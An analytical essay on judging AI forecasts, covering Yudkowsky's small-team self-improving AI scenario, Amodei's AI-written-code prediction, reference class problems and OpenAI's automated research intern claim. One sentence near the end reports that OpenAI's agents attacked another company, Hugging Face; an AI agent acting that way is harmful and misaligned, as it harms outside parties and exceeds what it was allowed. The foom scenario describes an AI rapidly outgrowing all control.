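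That summary concerns the growth of a single AI and doesn't mention the size of the team behind it. Yudkowsky described the team in June 2011, when he debated Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. He said that he and his colleagues "tend to visualize" the likely course of events as a scenario that somebody else had called "a brain in a box in a basement". In that scenario, a programming team much like the small AI projects of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with published research, works in its basement for a while, and creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

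He expected this partly because he thought few insights were missing. Later in the debate he put the number at about ten, and definitely not one or a thousand. He also believed the right program would need little computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom whose predictions were better*, which searches some 700 pages of the debate for testable claims, reports his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. If both beliefs were right, ten people in a basement would have a real chance.

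According to the post, he was quite wrong about computing power, because nearly all the progress since 2012 has depended on using much more of it. Some readers disagreed. One argued that people in 2008 would have got further with today's research papers and their own computers than with today's chips and no papers. I think the spending of AI companies suggests that the post is right. If so, one of the main reasons for expecting a small team has become weaker, though the forecast could still come true for another reason.

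Yudkowsky's description gives no date, headcount or probability, so it has several admissible readings. An admissible reading of a forecast is a precise version that its words and context at the time allow. "Real AI can come from a small team" is clearly admissible. "Real AI will probably come from a small team" is too, since he was describing how things were "likely" to go. "Only a small team will build it" is not admissible, because Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere in the debate that he couldn't rule out a large agency with huge amounts of hardware building it.

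*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* says he apparently believed that an organisation as small as his own institute could probably beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. As evidence, it quotes his remark in the 2011 debate that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when the government tries to develop AI. But he added that this might only reflect the technology of the time and could change over the next few decades. The remark is therefore not enough to support a forecast that small groups will still have the advantage decades later.

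The debate's motion didn't settle anything about team size either. At the start, the moderator asked for the exact statement, and Yudkowsky said he had forgotten it. Hanson recalled that it said the first to reach an intelligence explosion would "soon dominate a larger fraction" of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. In his blog post afterwards, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011), he described them as controlling a "much larger fraction". A share modestly larger than the earlier pioneers' would satisfy the first wording but might not satisfy the second. A company of many thousands of people could make either version true, so the motion could be true even if the forecast about a small team was false. Christiano made a similar distinction in 2022, when he said people were now mostly discussing whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300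 trillion. Habryka objected that this wasn't the scenario he or most people he talked to worried about.

### Did anyone call it a failed prediction?

In June 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a long list of points about Yudkowsky's views. One point criticises Yudkowsky's understanding of how research works and cites two of his predictions. Christiano describes the first as "incorrectly predicting" that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012. He describes the second as "expressing the view" that a small group rather than a large industry would probably produce real AI. He cites the page with the basement scenario for this view and says Yudkowsky had expressed it in many places.

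In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described a typical version of the scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. He originally wrote that Christiano had brought up Yudkowsky's expectation as a failed prediction. A reader objected that Christiano had applied "incorrectly" only to the Higgs boson and had merely reported the view about small groups. Byrnes apologised and changed his wording to say that Christiano had cited the view "as evidence against Eliezer's judgment and expertise". He remained confident that Christiano had intended readers to take it that way.

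I think both were right. The grammar supports the reader, and so does Christiano's comment to Habryka a month before his list, that the question was "not yet settled" although the evidence pointed strongly one way. But Christiano put the view next to a lost bet in a passage about Yudkowsky's poor grasp of research, so he clearly meant it as a criticism, and he could think the forecast unreasonable long before it resolved.

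Asking Christiano what he meant would settle the dispute with Byrnes, but not whether Yudkowsky's forecast has failed. The event it describes, an AI that reprograms itself until it far surpasses everything around it, hasn't happened. If it happened inside a company with thousands of employees, the forecast would have missed on the "probably" reading but would not be refuted on the "can" reading. If "likely" means 70%, as it did for most of Wark's intelligence analysts, the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49 on the "probably" reading.

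Even then somebody would have to decide who had built the AI. If nine people in that company had written the decisive program, Yudkowsky's defenders could credit a small group, while his critics could reply that the nine had used the company's computers, data and earlier models. The basement scenario allows the team to use published research, but it doesn't mention a thousand colleagues or hardware that costs billions.

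### Who is on the team

Habryka and Christiano already had this problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3. A third way to count is by the names on the papers that introduced the models, which list six people for GPT-2 and 31 for GPT-3.

| Way of counting | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's estimate of the people involved | Far fewer than 10 | Probably fewer than 10 | – |
| Authors of the paper | 6 | 31 | – |
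| Habryka's recollection of OpenAI's size | About 30 | About 60 | – |
| Davis's count of listed contributors | – | – | 290 |

If a small team has at most ten people, GPT-2's team was small by the first two counts but not the third, and GPT-3's was small only by Christiano's. There is only one figure here for GPT-4, and it also depends on choices OpenAI made when it wrote the list. Comparing Christiano's figure for GPT-3 with Davis's for GPT-4 suggests that the team grew about thirtyfold, but much of the apparent growth could come from the change in counting method.

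Infrastructure explains part of the difference. Suppose 40 engineers run a computing cluster that ten projects share equally. One could add all 40 to each project's headcount, since no project could have done without the cluster, or add four to each. Christiano's remark about how one divides up infrastructure refers to a choice like this. The first method counts the same engineers ten times if somebody adds up the projects. The second gives a fairer idea of the labour involved, but it doesn't show that a team of ten couldn't have done the work without a cluster.

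In a list of names, a person who spent two weeks on a model also counts the same as one who spent two years. If, for illustration, the 290 people on the GPT-4 list gave it a quarter of their working time on average, they did the work of about 73 full-time staff. OpenAI hasn't published the actual average.

Leaving out lawyers and product managers would shrink the GPT-4 team but would hardly affect whether it meets a 10-person limit, because getting from 290 people to ten means leaving out almost 97% of the list. The count could also go up. OpenAI thanks its whole staff right after the list, and it would be odd to say that Microsoft, which supplied the computers, or Nvidia, which designed the chips, contributed nothing. If suppliers count, no frontier model has ever come from a small team, and the forecast can't come true.

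### Frontier models since 2025

Newer models have widened the range of team sizes. Google's July 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors. The Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists about 200, 18 of them as core contributors. If the limit for a small team is ten people, neither model qualifies, even when only DeepSeek's core contributors count. If the limit is 20, R1 qualifies only when the count is restricted to core contributors.

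Like GPT-4, these models are counterexamples to the claim that only small teams will push the frontier forward. They also weaken the claim that small teams will produce most frontier models. But two well-known reports don't cover every frontier model, and even a full list would leave out other kinds of advance. For example, a 10-person team could invent a training method that every large company then uses, and counting the people who worked on each company's models would miss that contribution.

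Habryka's later version, about lots of small groups less than 12 months behind, is easier to satisfy than his original guess, because a group that is 11 months behind isn't pushing the frontier forward. It also differs from his 2022 estimate that, if frontier models came to cost at least $100 million, their makers would have about three years before a 10-person team could reproduce the results for a tenth of the cost. The two estimates may be consistent, since the later one gives neither the size of the groups nor their budget. But a reader who remembers only "12 months" will think he became much more optimistic about 10-person teams, even though he said he had become less optimistic.

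R1 satisfies the part about timing. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, which OpenAI had first shown in September 2024. So DeepSeek was about four months behind on those tests. Whether DeepSeek was a small group depends on counting 18 people or 200, but either way it is only one group, and Habryka expected lots of them.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project measured a four-month gap between Chinese and American models. That is also well within Habryka's 12 months, but it is a gap between countries and doesn't show how many people built the models. Testing his claim would require both the lag and the headcount for the same group. Companies don't have to publish lists of contributors, and those that do can choose whom to include.

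A model called s1 comes closer to what Habryka had in mind. Ten researchers, several of them at Stanford University, released it at the end of January 2025, less than five months after OpenAI first showed an early version of o1. It beat that version on competition mathematics but did worse on graduate-level science questions. The team trained it on only 1,000 worked problems, but they started from a model built by the Chinese company Alibaba, and a Google model wrote the solutions. So s1 shows a small group within a year of the frontier, at least in mathematics, only if the people who built those two models don't count as part of the group.

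## Choosing whose work is counted and which past cases to compare

A forecast's population is the set of people, teams, firms or output counted when judging its claim. Whether s1's team includes the makers of its starting model is a question about the population. Choosing a different population can turn a failed forecast into a successful one. People often confuse this with choosing a reference class, the set of past cases they use to estimate how often to expect an outcome. The reference class affects how surprising an outcome is, but not whether the forecast comes true.

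Suppose somebody says on an October evening that it will rain in London tomorrow. People may disagree about whether a shower at Heathrow counts, and the answer can decide whether the forecast was right. They may also disagree about whether to compare tomorrow with all October days or only with those that follow a sharp drop in air pressure. Rain is more surprising under the first comparison, but the choice of comparison doesn't affect whether it rains.

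### What Amodei said in March 2025

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in the United States, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Michael Froman, the Council's president, asked him about jobs, and whether people would soon do many more interesting things or sit on the sofa collecting a basic income.

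Amodei thought AI was making the most progress in programming. He said that "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He said programmers would still have to specify what an app was for, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive until it took over those tasks too.

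The 90% forecast has a number and a deadline, 10 September 2025 at the latest, but Amodei didn't say whose code it covers. "The code" could mean all the code in the world, the code that professionals write, Anthropic's code, or the code of the teams that use AI most. He also didn't say what counts as code. One could count only "merged" lines, which engineers have added to their shared codebase, or every useful line, including those in a script that somebody runs once and deletes.

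### One forecast, four readings

In October 2025, seven months after the talk, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated AI's share of the code under several readings. His post, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs*, draws on public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

| Whose code | What counts | Greenblatt's estimate, October 2025 |
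|---|---|---|
| All professional programmers | Not specified | No figure, but the forecast looks "substantially worse" than for Anthropic alone |
| Everyone at Anthropic | Merged lines | About 50% |
| Everyone at Anthropic | Any useful code, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure |
| Some teams at Anthropic | Merged lines | About 90%, on a minority of teams |

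Greenblatt judged the forecast mainly on merged code across Anthropic and concluded that it had failed. He counted any code of a kind that employees write or might have written, even if nobody would have bothered without AI, such as a quick web page for viewing the results of an experiment. He excluded code that AI systems produce during their own training, code that is really training data, and probably one-off scripts that nobody merges.

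He called it charitable to look only at Anthropic. The figures for other places were in fact lower, although AI might have written a larger share there, since a lot of business software is routine and AI research is not. In September 2025 two reporters at The Information took Amodei to have meant all code and asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade him. Claude gave him an F. Citing industry surveys, it put AI's share at about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reaches production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates could be off by a lot and the true share would still be below 90%.

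The reporters also heard a possible defence from Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of front-end code, which produces the parts of a website users see. He thought the share was much lower for the back-end code that runs everything else.

### "That is absolutely true"

Amodei thought his forecast had come true. According to Greenblatt, Amodei said in September 2025 that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The forecast fails at 70% and succeeds at 90%, so this range doesn't show whether he was right.

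In a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, Amodei recalled his forecast and said that within Anthropic and some companies it works with, "that is absolutely true". When Benioff started to ask whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly". His answer narrowed the claim from all of Anthropic and some companies it works with to an unspecified number of teams.

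Amodei's "many teams" and Greenblatt's "minority of teams" could both be accurate, since a large company can have many teams that use AI for more than 90% of their code while most teams use it for less. But a forecast about some teams is very easy to satisfy, because the more teams a company has, the more likely at least one is far above average. If half the teams at a company use AI for 90% of their code and the other half for 10%, and they all write the same amount, the company's average is 50%.

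News articles mostly repeated the claim about the whole company. Greenblatt didn't blame the journalists, because Amodei never clearly withdrew the claim. Greenblatt conceded that someone who read the entire exchange could get roughly the right idea.

### The figures for 2026

Anthropic published higher numbers in 2026, but each measures something slightly different. In January, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, the company's programming tool, wrote that AI was producing all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of everyone else's at Anthropic. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports a range of 70% to 90% from a company spokesperson.

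Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code count, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, also said "90%-plus" on a podcast, according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*.

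Then in October Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. The prospectus stated that Claude had written more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, and Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports the same figure from an amended filing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company never defined a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a whole set of changes.

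| Company and date | AI's share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 90% | All code, including scripts and experiments (leaders' estimate) |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |
| Google, October 2024 | 25% | New code that engineers reviewed and accepted |
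| Google, late 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google, 2026 | 75% | New code |

Both readings that cover everyone at Anthropic therefore seem to have come true late. The reading about all useful code may have been nearly true when Greenblatt wrote, and it was true by June 2026, nine months after the deadline, according to the leaders' estimate. The stricter reading came true by September 2026, a year late, if "contributions" means merged code. Greenblatt had guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the date of the talk. At 14 months Anthropic still claimed only "more than 80%", so even his guess may have been slightly too early.

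In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An extra year would have made the forecast right for Anthropic as a whole, but in March 2025 he gave a range only three months wide.

For programmers in general, the forecast had probably not come true by the time Google reported 75%, since Google builds AI and most companies don't. The other firms in Thubron's list range from Microsoft, at 20% to 30% for some of its code, to Chime, a financial technology company, at 84%. He warns that these numbers aren't always comparable, because some companies count new code, others count shipped code, and others count any work that AI assisted.

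A prospectus is better evidence than a remark on stage, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that nobody outside the company had verified several of its operating figures, and the 90% figure came from its internal records. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so a high figure also helps it market the product.

Another figure in the prospectus helps to check the 90%. Between July and September 2026, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it by hand. If AI wrote 90% of the 2026 code, each engineer wrote the other 10%, which is about 4.5 times as much as in 2024. That seems unlikely, because according to the prospectus engineers spend more and more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. If they wrote no more by hand than before, AI's share of the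 lines must have been at least 44/45, or about 98%. So either the true share was well above 90%, or Anthropic measured contributions by something other than their length.

AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the blogger John Gruber returned to the forecast a year after the talk. He suggested that people might be writing about as many lines as before while AI wrote ten times as many on top, for apps nobody would otherwise have made. AI's share would then be about 91%, without replacing any human work. He thought it "may well be true" that AI was writing 90% of all lines by then, though he had no measurement.

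A study in *Science* that Nolan mentions measured something similar and found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub, a site where developers share code. But its data stop around the end of 2024, before Amodei's forecast, and leave out the private, throwaway programs that Gruber had in mind.

AI's share of the code is also a poor measure of how much work AI saves. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. A reader found this surprisingly low and expected at least a fourfold gain if the 90% meant merged code, since good companies check what they merge.

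### How much credit the critics earned

Greenblatt also estimated how wrong Amodei had been. Greenblatt had predicted that the 90% level wouldn't be reached in time, and guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" of credit if he had written down his own probabilities.

Amodei gave no probability for this forecast, so Greenblatt inferred one. A range of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half months, and from that he put the chance of success within six months at around 65%. That leaves a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt didn't state his own number, so suppose that a critic gave failure an 80% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the critic's gain when the forecast fails is

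log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.19 bits.

The 80% is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. A critic who gave failure a 70% chance would gain exactly 1 bit, and one who was certain of failure would gain 1.51. Greenblatt's phrase therefore fits any critic who thought failure somewhat more than 70% likely. The result depends more on the inferred 35%. Elsewhere in the talk, Amodei said he was 70% or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. If he was also 75% confident about the code, a critic who gave failure an 80% chance would gain 1.68 bits.

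The choice of population determines which forecaster scores better. If AI had written 90% of the code in time, Amodei would have outscored the critic by log₂(0.65 / 0.20), or 1.70 bits. A judge who accepts "some teams at Anthropic" as the population would give him that lead, while one who insists on merged code across the company would put the critic ahead by 1.19 bits. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a sensible critic would have thought success on some teams much more likely than success across the company.

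### Would the audience have understood it that way?

Once the results are in, forecasters and critics can both look for a population that suits them. Even if a population fits the results well, it should be ruled out if the forecaster's audience would not have understood the claim to refer to it at the time.

Most listeners would have taken Amodei's forecast to be about professional programming as a whole. He was answering a question about employment in general, before an audience of about 150 people in the hall and about 350 online, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. He spoke of "coding, programming" as one area of work, and soon afterwards said that AI would eventually be able to do everything people can "in every industry". The "we" in "what we are finding", which introduced the forecast, might refer to Anthropic, but the finding was about the wider world.

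Reports from the days after a talk are good evidence of how people understood it, since the journalists don't yet know whether its forecasts will come true. Gruber quotes a Business Insider report that AI could be writing "all of the code in our software" within a year.

Nobody in the audience could have guessed that Amodei meant some teams at Anthropic, so that population fails the test. Anthropic as a whole probably fails it too. On the natural reading, Amodei was wrong. Greenblatt's charitable reading was still useful, because a forecast that misses its deadline even at the company most likely to meet it has almost certainly missed it everywhere else.

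The test also protects forecasters from unfair criticism. Amodei complained that people considered his forecast false "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". If anyone did argue this, they were unfair, because he had told the audience that programmers would still be needed and would become more productive.

It can't settle every question, since people who come to hear about foreign policy are unlikely to have a view on whether a one-off script counts as code. Greenblatt thought most people have something close to merged lines in mind, which is plausible for programmers but a guess for anyone else.

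The same test applies to the forecasts about small teams. When Oliver Habryka discussed the teams behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, he gave the size of OpenAI's whole staff. His readers would have expected him to count later companies the same way, so he couldn't fairly switch to counting only DeepSeek's 18 core contributors after R1 came out.

### Which past cases to compare

How surprising the outcome seems depends on what it is compared with. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits to about 50% in roughly eight months. That looks very fast compared with Google, which took about a year to go from 25% to 50%, but slow compared with Chime, which said its share went from 29% to 84% in four months. Both comparisons are reasonable, though the companies count differently, and neither changes the fact that 50% is less than 90%.

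Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons wants to know his chance of living to 80. He belongs to the class of 60-year-old men, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But there may be too few smoking marathon runners to give a reliable figure, and using the class of smokers would give him a lower chance than using the class of marathon runners.

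Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects all the main theories of probability. Many philosophers had thought it affected only the theory that defines probability as a frequency. Treating a probability as a person's degree of belief avoids the problem only if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, and then nobody has a reason to rely on those beliefs. If beliefs have to fit the evidence, somebody must decide which evidence, and the problem returns. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, makes the same point about doctors, who have to decide which facts about a patient should shape their judgment.

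Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The man has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, and the two don't contradict each other. Hájek accepts that this leaves open which number the man should use when he plans his pension.

### Software projects or scientific research

People who forecast what small teams will do also have to choose which past cases to compare them with. Habryka used past software projects, in which small teams had sometimes beaten much larger ones, while Robin Hanson used research and innovation in general.

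About ten years after his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson set out his argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thought people expected one AI project to race ahead of the world mainly because they believed AI progress is unusually "lumpy", arriving in a few large packages instead of many small ones. On that view, a team that made a big enough advance could leave everyone else behind. But he wrote that studies of innovation clearly show that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances, and that computer science and AI had followed the same pattern so far. He accepted that there were exceptions, such as nuclear weapons.

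Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of the game, and still played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, and nor should one large advance in AI change estimates of how often such advances happen by much. Two in a row would be stronger evidence.

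Yudkowsky had also asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed a test of citation counts that anyone could run. Other researchers had found that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. If progress in machine learning were much lumpier than elsewhere, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson expected no great difference.

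Hanson soon noticed a possible flaw. Citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field instead of how large an advance it makes. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better, and a lumpy field would look like any other. He thought this unlikely and suggested looking at the value of patents as well.

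A commenter raised a more serious problem. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none of them produced an explosion by itself, but together they raised the largest possible yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. So even if Hanson is right that research advances in small steps, he could be wrong that abilities do too.

Hanson's argument also bears on only some claims about small teams. If progress consists of many small advances, a team of ten could easily make one but is unlikely to make enough to overtake everybody else. Suppose a year's progress takes 100 equal steps and 1,000 researchers share the work evenly. A team of ten would make one step, which is a real contribution but not enough to pull ahead. If a single discovery were worth 50 of those steps, the team that found it would be far ahead. Hanson's reference class is therefore evidence against Yudkowsky's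 basement scenario, but it is little evidence against Habryka's guess that small teams would keep pushing the frontier forward.

Software projects are the closer comparison for Habryka's guess if AI development still resembles ordinary software development. That was easier to believe when a few people could train a leading model. Ten programmers can write an excellent text editor on their laptops, but a frontier model now needs hardware worth billions of dollars. Someone might therefore prefer to compare AI with industries such as chip manufacturing, where small teams design useful parts but don't build the factories.

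### When two reference classes disagree

Suppose the estimated chance that a team of ten will release a leading model by some date is 50% based on past software projects and 10% based on capital-heavy industries. These numbers are invented, but gaps of this size are common. Suppose also that a forecaster says 60%, and a team of ten succeeds.

The forecast's own score is the same in either comparison, but its margin depends on which figure it is compared with. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster beat the software figure by log₂(0.60 / 0.50), or 0.26 bits, and the industry figure by log₂(0.60 / 0.10), or 2.58 bits. An admirer and a rival could both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether the forecast was brilliant or ordinary, because they chose different comparisons. *By what metric do you judge a reference class* remarked that one can almost always pick a class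 that gives the desired result, and offered $100 to anyone who could explain how to judge between classes.

Averaging the two classes gives 30%, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the two classes give different numbers. Forecasters give readers more information by reporting both numbers and saying which comparison seems closer, preferably before the outcome is known. The outcome then also provides some evidence about which class was the better basis for the forecast.

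*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that people who make many predictions at once can use statistics to reduce the problem of choosing which past cases to compare, although those methods can't solve it for any individual case. Somebody who forecasts AI's share of the code at 200 companies could learn from the results which comparisons work best, but somebody who forecasts who will build the first human-level AI will have only one outcome to learn from.

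## Fixing the definitions: research intern, AI-led research, one-person company

Dario Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was hard to judge because he hadn't said whose code he meant, though people roughly agree on what code is. Other forecasts depend on terms with no settled meaning. In October 2025, OpenAI said it hoped to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had one and defined the term in the same announcement.

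When a forecast uses a term like "research intern", it helps to ask whether anyone defined the term before they knew the outcome, who wrote the definition, and whether an outsider can check that the facts fit it.

A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad does well on all three. The organisers award medals under rules that are much older than Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky, and neither man had any say in them. Anyone who knows enough mathematics can check a program's published answers.

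### From "intern-level" to "under human direction"

Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the goal in a livestream. Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Pachocki said that the intern should significantly speed up human research and that the 2028 system should run its own research projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

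These dates were targets, though a reporter at The Information called the one for the intern a "very specific prediction". The date was specific, but "intern" could mean a student who needs help every hour or a doctoral candidate who finishes a publishable paper over the summer. Altman's written version of the goal also had the intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. OpenAI's later definition doesn't include that requirement.

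Pachocki made the term "research intern" clearer in March 2026. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) quotes him as wanting a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". Heaven describes the intern as taking on a small number of specific research problems by itself. Pachocki added that people would still be in charge and set the goals.

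If task length is the only criterion, OpenAI may already have had its intern by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports from the same interview that AI was taking a weekend to finish experiments that used to take Pachocki a week to code. He still wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", so he must have expected more of the intern than the ability to do longer tasks.

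In a podcast that spring, the host asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached the research intern milestone, and whether he watched a specific workflow. The Transcript Desk gives his answer in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Pachocki said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work autonomously and in how specific its task has to be. A person might give an intern a particular idea for improving a model. He didn't expect any system that year to manage an instruction like "Go solve alignment" (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend). He didn't name a workflow, or say how many hours of autonomous work would be enough or how often the system would have to succeed.

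One of his colleagues used a different standard. In July Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, the company's latest model at the time, over a human research intern for most tasks. By that standard, OpenAI had built its AI research intern two months early. But Brown could prefer a model because it is fast and always available, even if a human intern could work alone for longer.

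OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) then declared the goal met. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take "a skilled researcher a few days".

| Date | Source | What the intern had to do | Human help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman and Pachocki | Work at an intern's level and speed up human research | Not specified |
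| March 2026 | Pachocki | Tasks that would take a person a few days | People set the goals |
| Spring 2026 | Pachocki | Carry out specific technical ideas | More than a full researcher would need |
| July 2026 | Brown | Be preferable to a human intern for most tasks | Not specified |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Well-defined tasks, including some of a few days | "Under human direction" |

"Under human direction" has two possible meanings. It can mean that a person chooses the task and judges the result, which fits everything Pachocki said in the spring. It can also mean that a person steers the system while it works, so a system that needs help every hour would qualify. The word "including" also makes the definition easier to meet. Taken literally, it requires the system to complete some tasks that take a few days, no matter how many others it fails.

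OpenAI therefore specified the length of the tasks six months before its deadline but left the amount of human help undefined until it announced success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Gear Live thought the figures were probably accurate but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

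### Which figures bear on the definition

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour, the figure that attracted the most attention. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. The figure is therefore about 25 hours of running time per human workday. Three agents running through an office day would produce roughly that number, and so would one agent running around the clock. The figure does not show how hard the tasks were or whether the agents finished them.

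Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the figure to mean more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked, but running time isn't the same as output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, which doesn't show how many researchers those agents could replace.

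Several other figures also measure activity. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI noted that its computing supply had also grown a lot. Researchers were asking for less technical help on an internal channel, and one team had stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions. This evidence suggests that agents have changed how people at OpenAI work, but it is little help in deciding whether a system can do a task that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

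OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but somebody had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

Even the longest tasks in that group would take a person one working day, while a few days means at least two. OpenAI's text gives no success rate for tasks of that length. Longer tasks are probably harder to finish without help. Suppose that half of the successful one-day tasks needed no intervention, and that a three-day task is like three of them in a row. Then only one in eight three-day tasks would need no intervention. Doug Downey, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made the general point in Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for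 its first autonomous AI research intern* that the odds of getting several tasks right in a row tend to fall, though he warned that his own tests might be out of date. The one-in-eight figure may be too low, since a researcher who clears up a misunderstanding on the first day might not have to do it again on the second.

OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and wrote that agents still need "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks. It expected research as a whole to speed up by less than the increases it measured. In an appendix, it defined "researcher" in these figures as anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Some of the successful tasks may therefore have been repairs or routine engineering that few people would call research.

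The claim is plausible as OpenAI worded it. A system that completes some tasks of a few days with several corrections would satisfy that wording, and human interns need correcting too. But many people probably took "autonomous" to mean that a researcher could hand over a problem on Monday and collect the answer on Thursday, and the published figures don't establish that.

Some critics held OpenAI to more than its stated goal. Gear Live suggested watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. Faster releases would be a good sign that AI is speeding up research, but a company could have a competent automated intern and still release models slowly. OpenAI, for example, had just paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* objected that the published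 indicators don't count reproducible discoveries or improvements that ended up in a model. This complaint is fairer, because Pachocki had said at the start that the intern should significantly accelerate research. OpenAI's evidence for that acceleration is mainly the impression of many of its own staff.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic grades the work by how much autonomy Claude has, and the 26% refers to level 4, at which Claude leads the work under human supervision.

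In ordinary English, the person who leads a research project usually chooses the question and decides when to give up. A system that is given a question, then plans and carries out the work, leads in a narrower sense. The two senses can give very different percentages for how much research AI leads. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, so they would lead very little research if leading meant setting its direction. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's 26%, because the companies measured different things.

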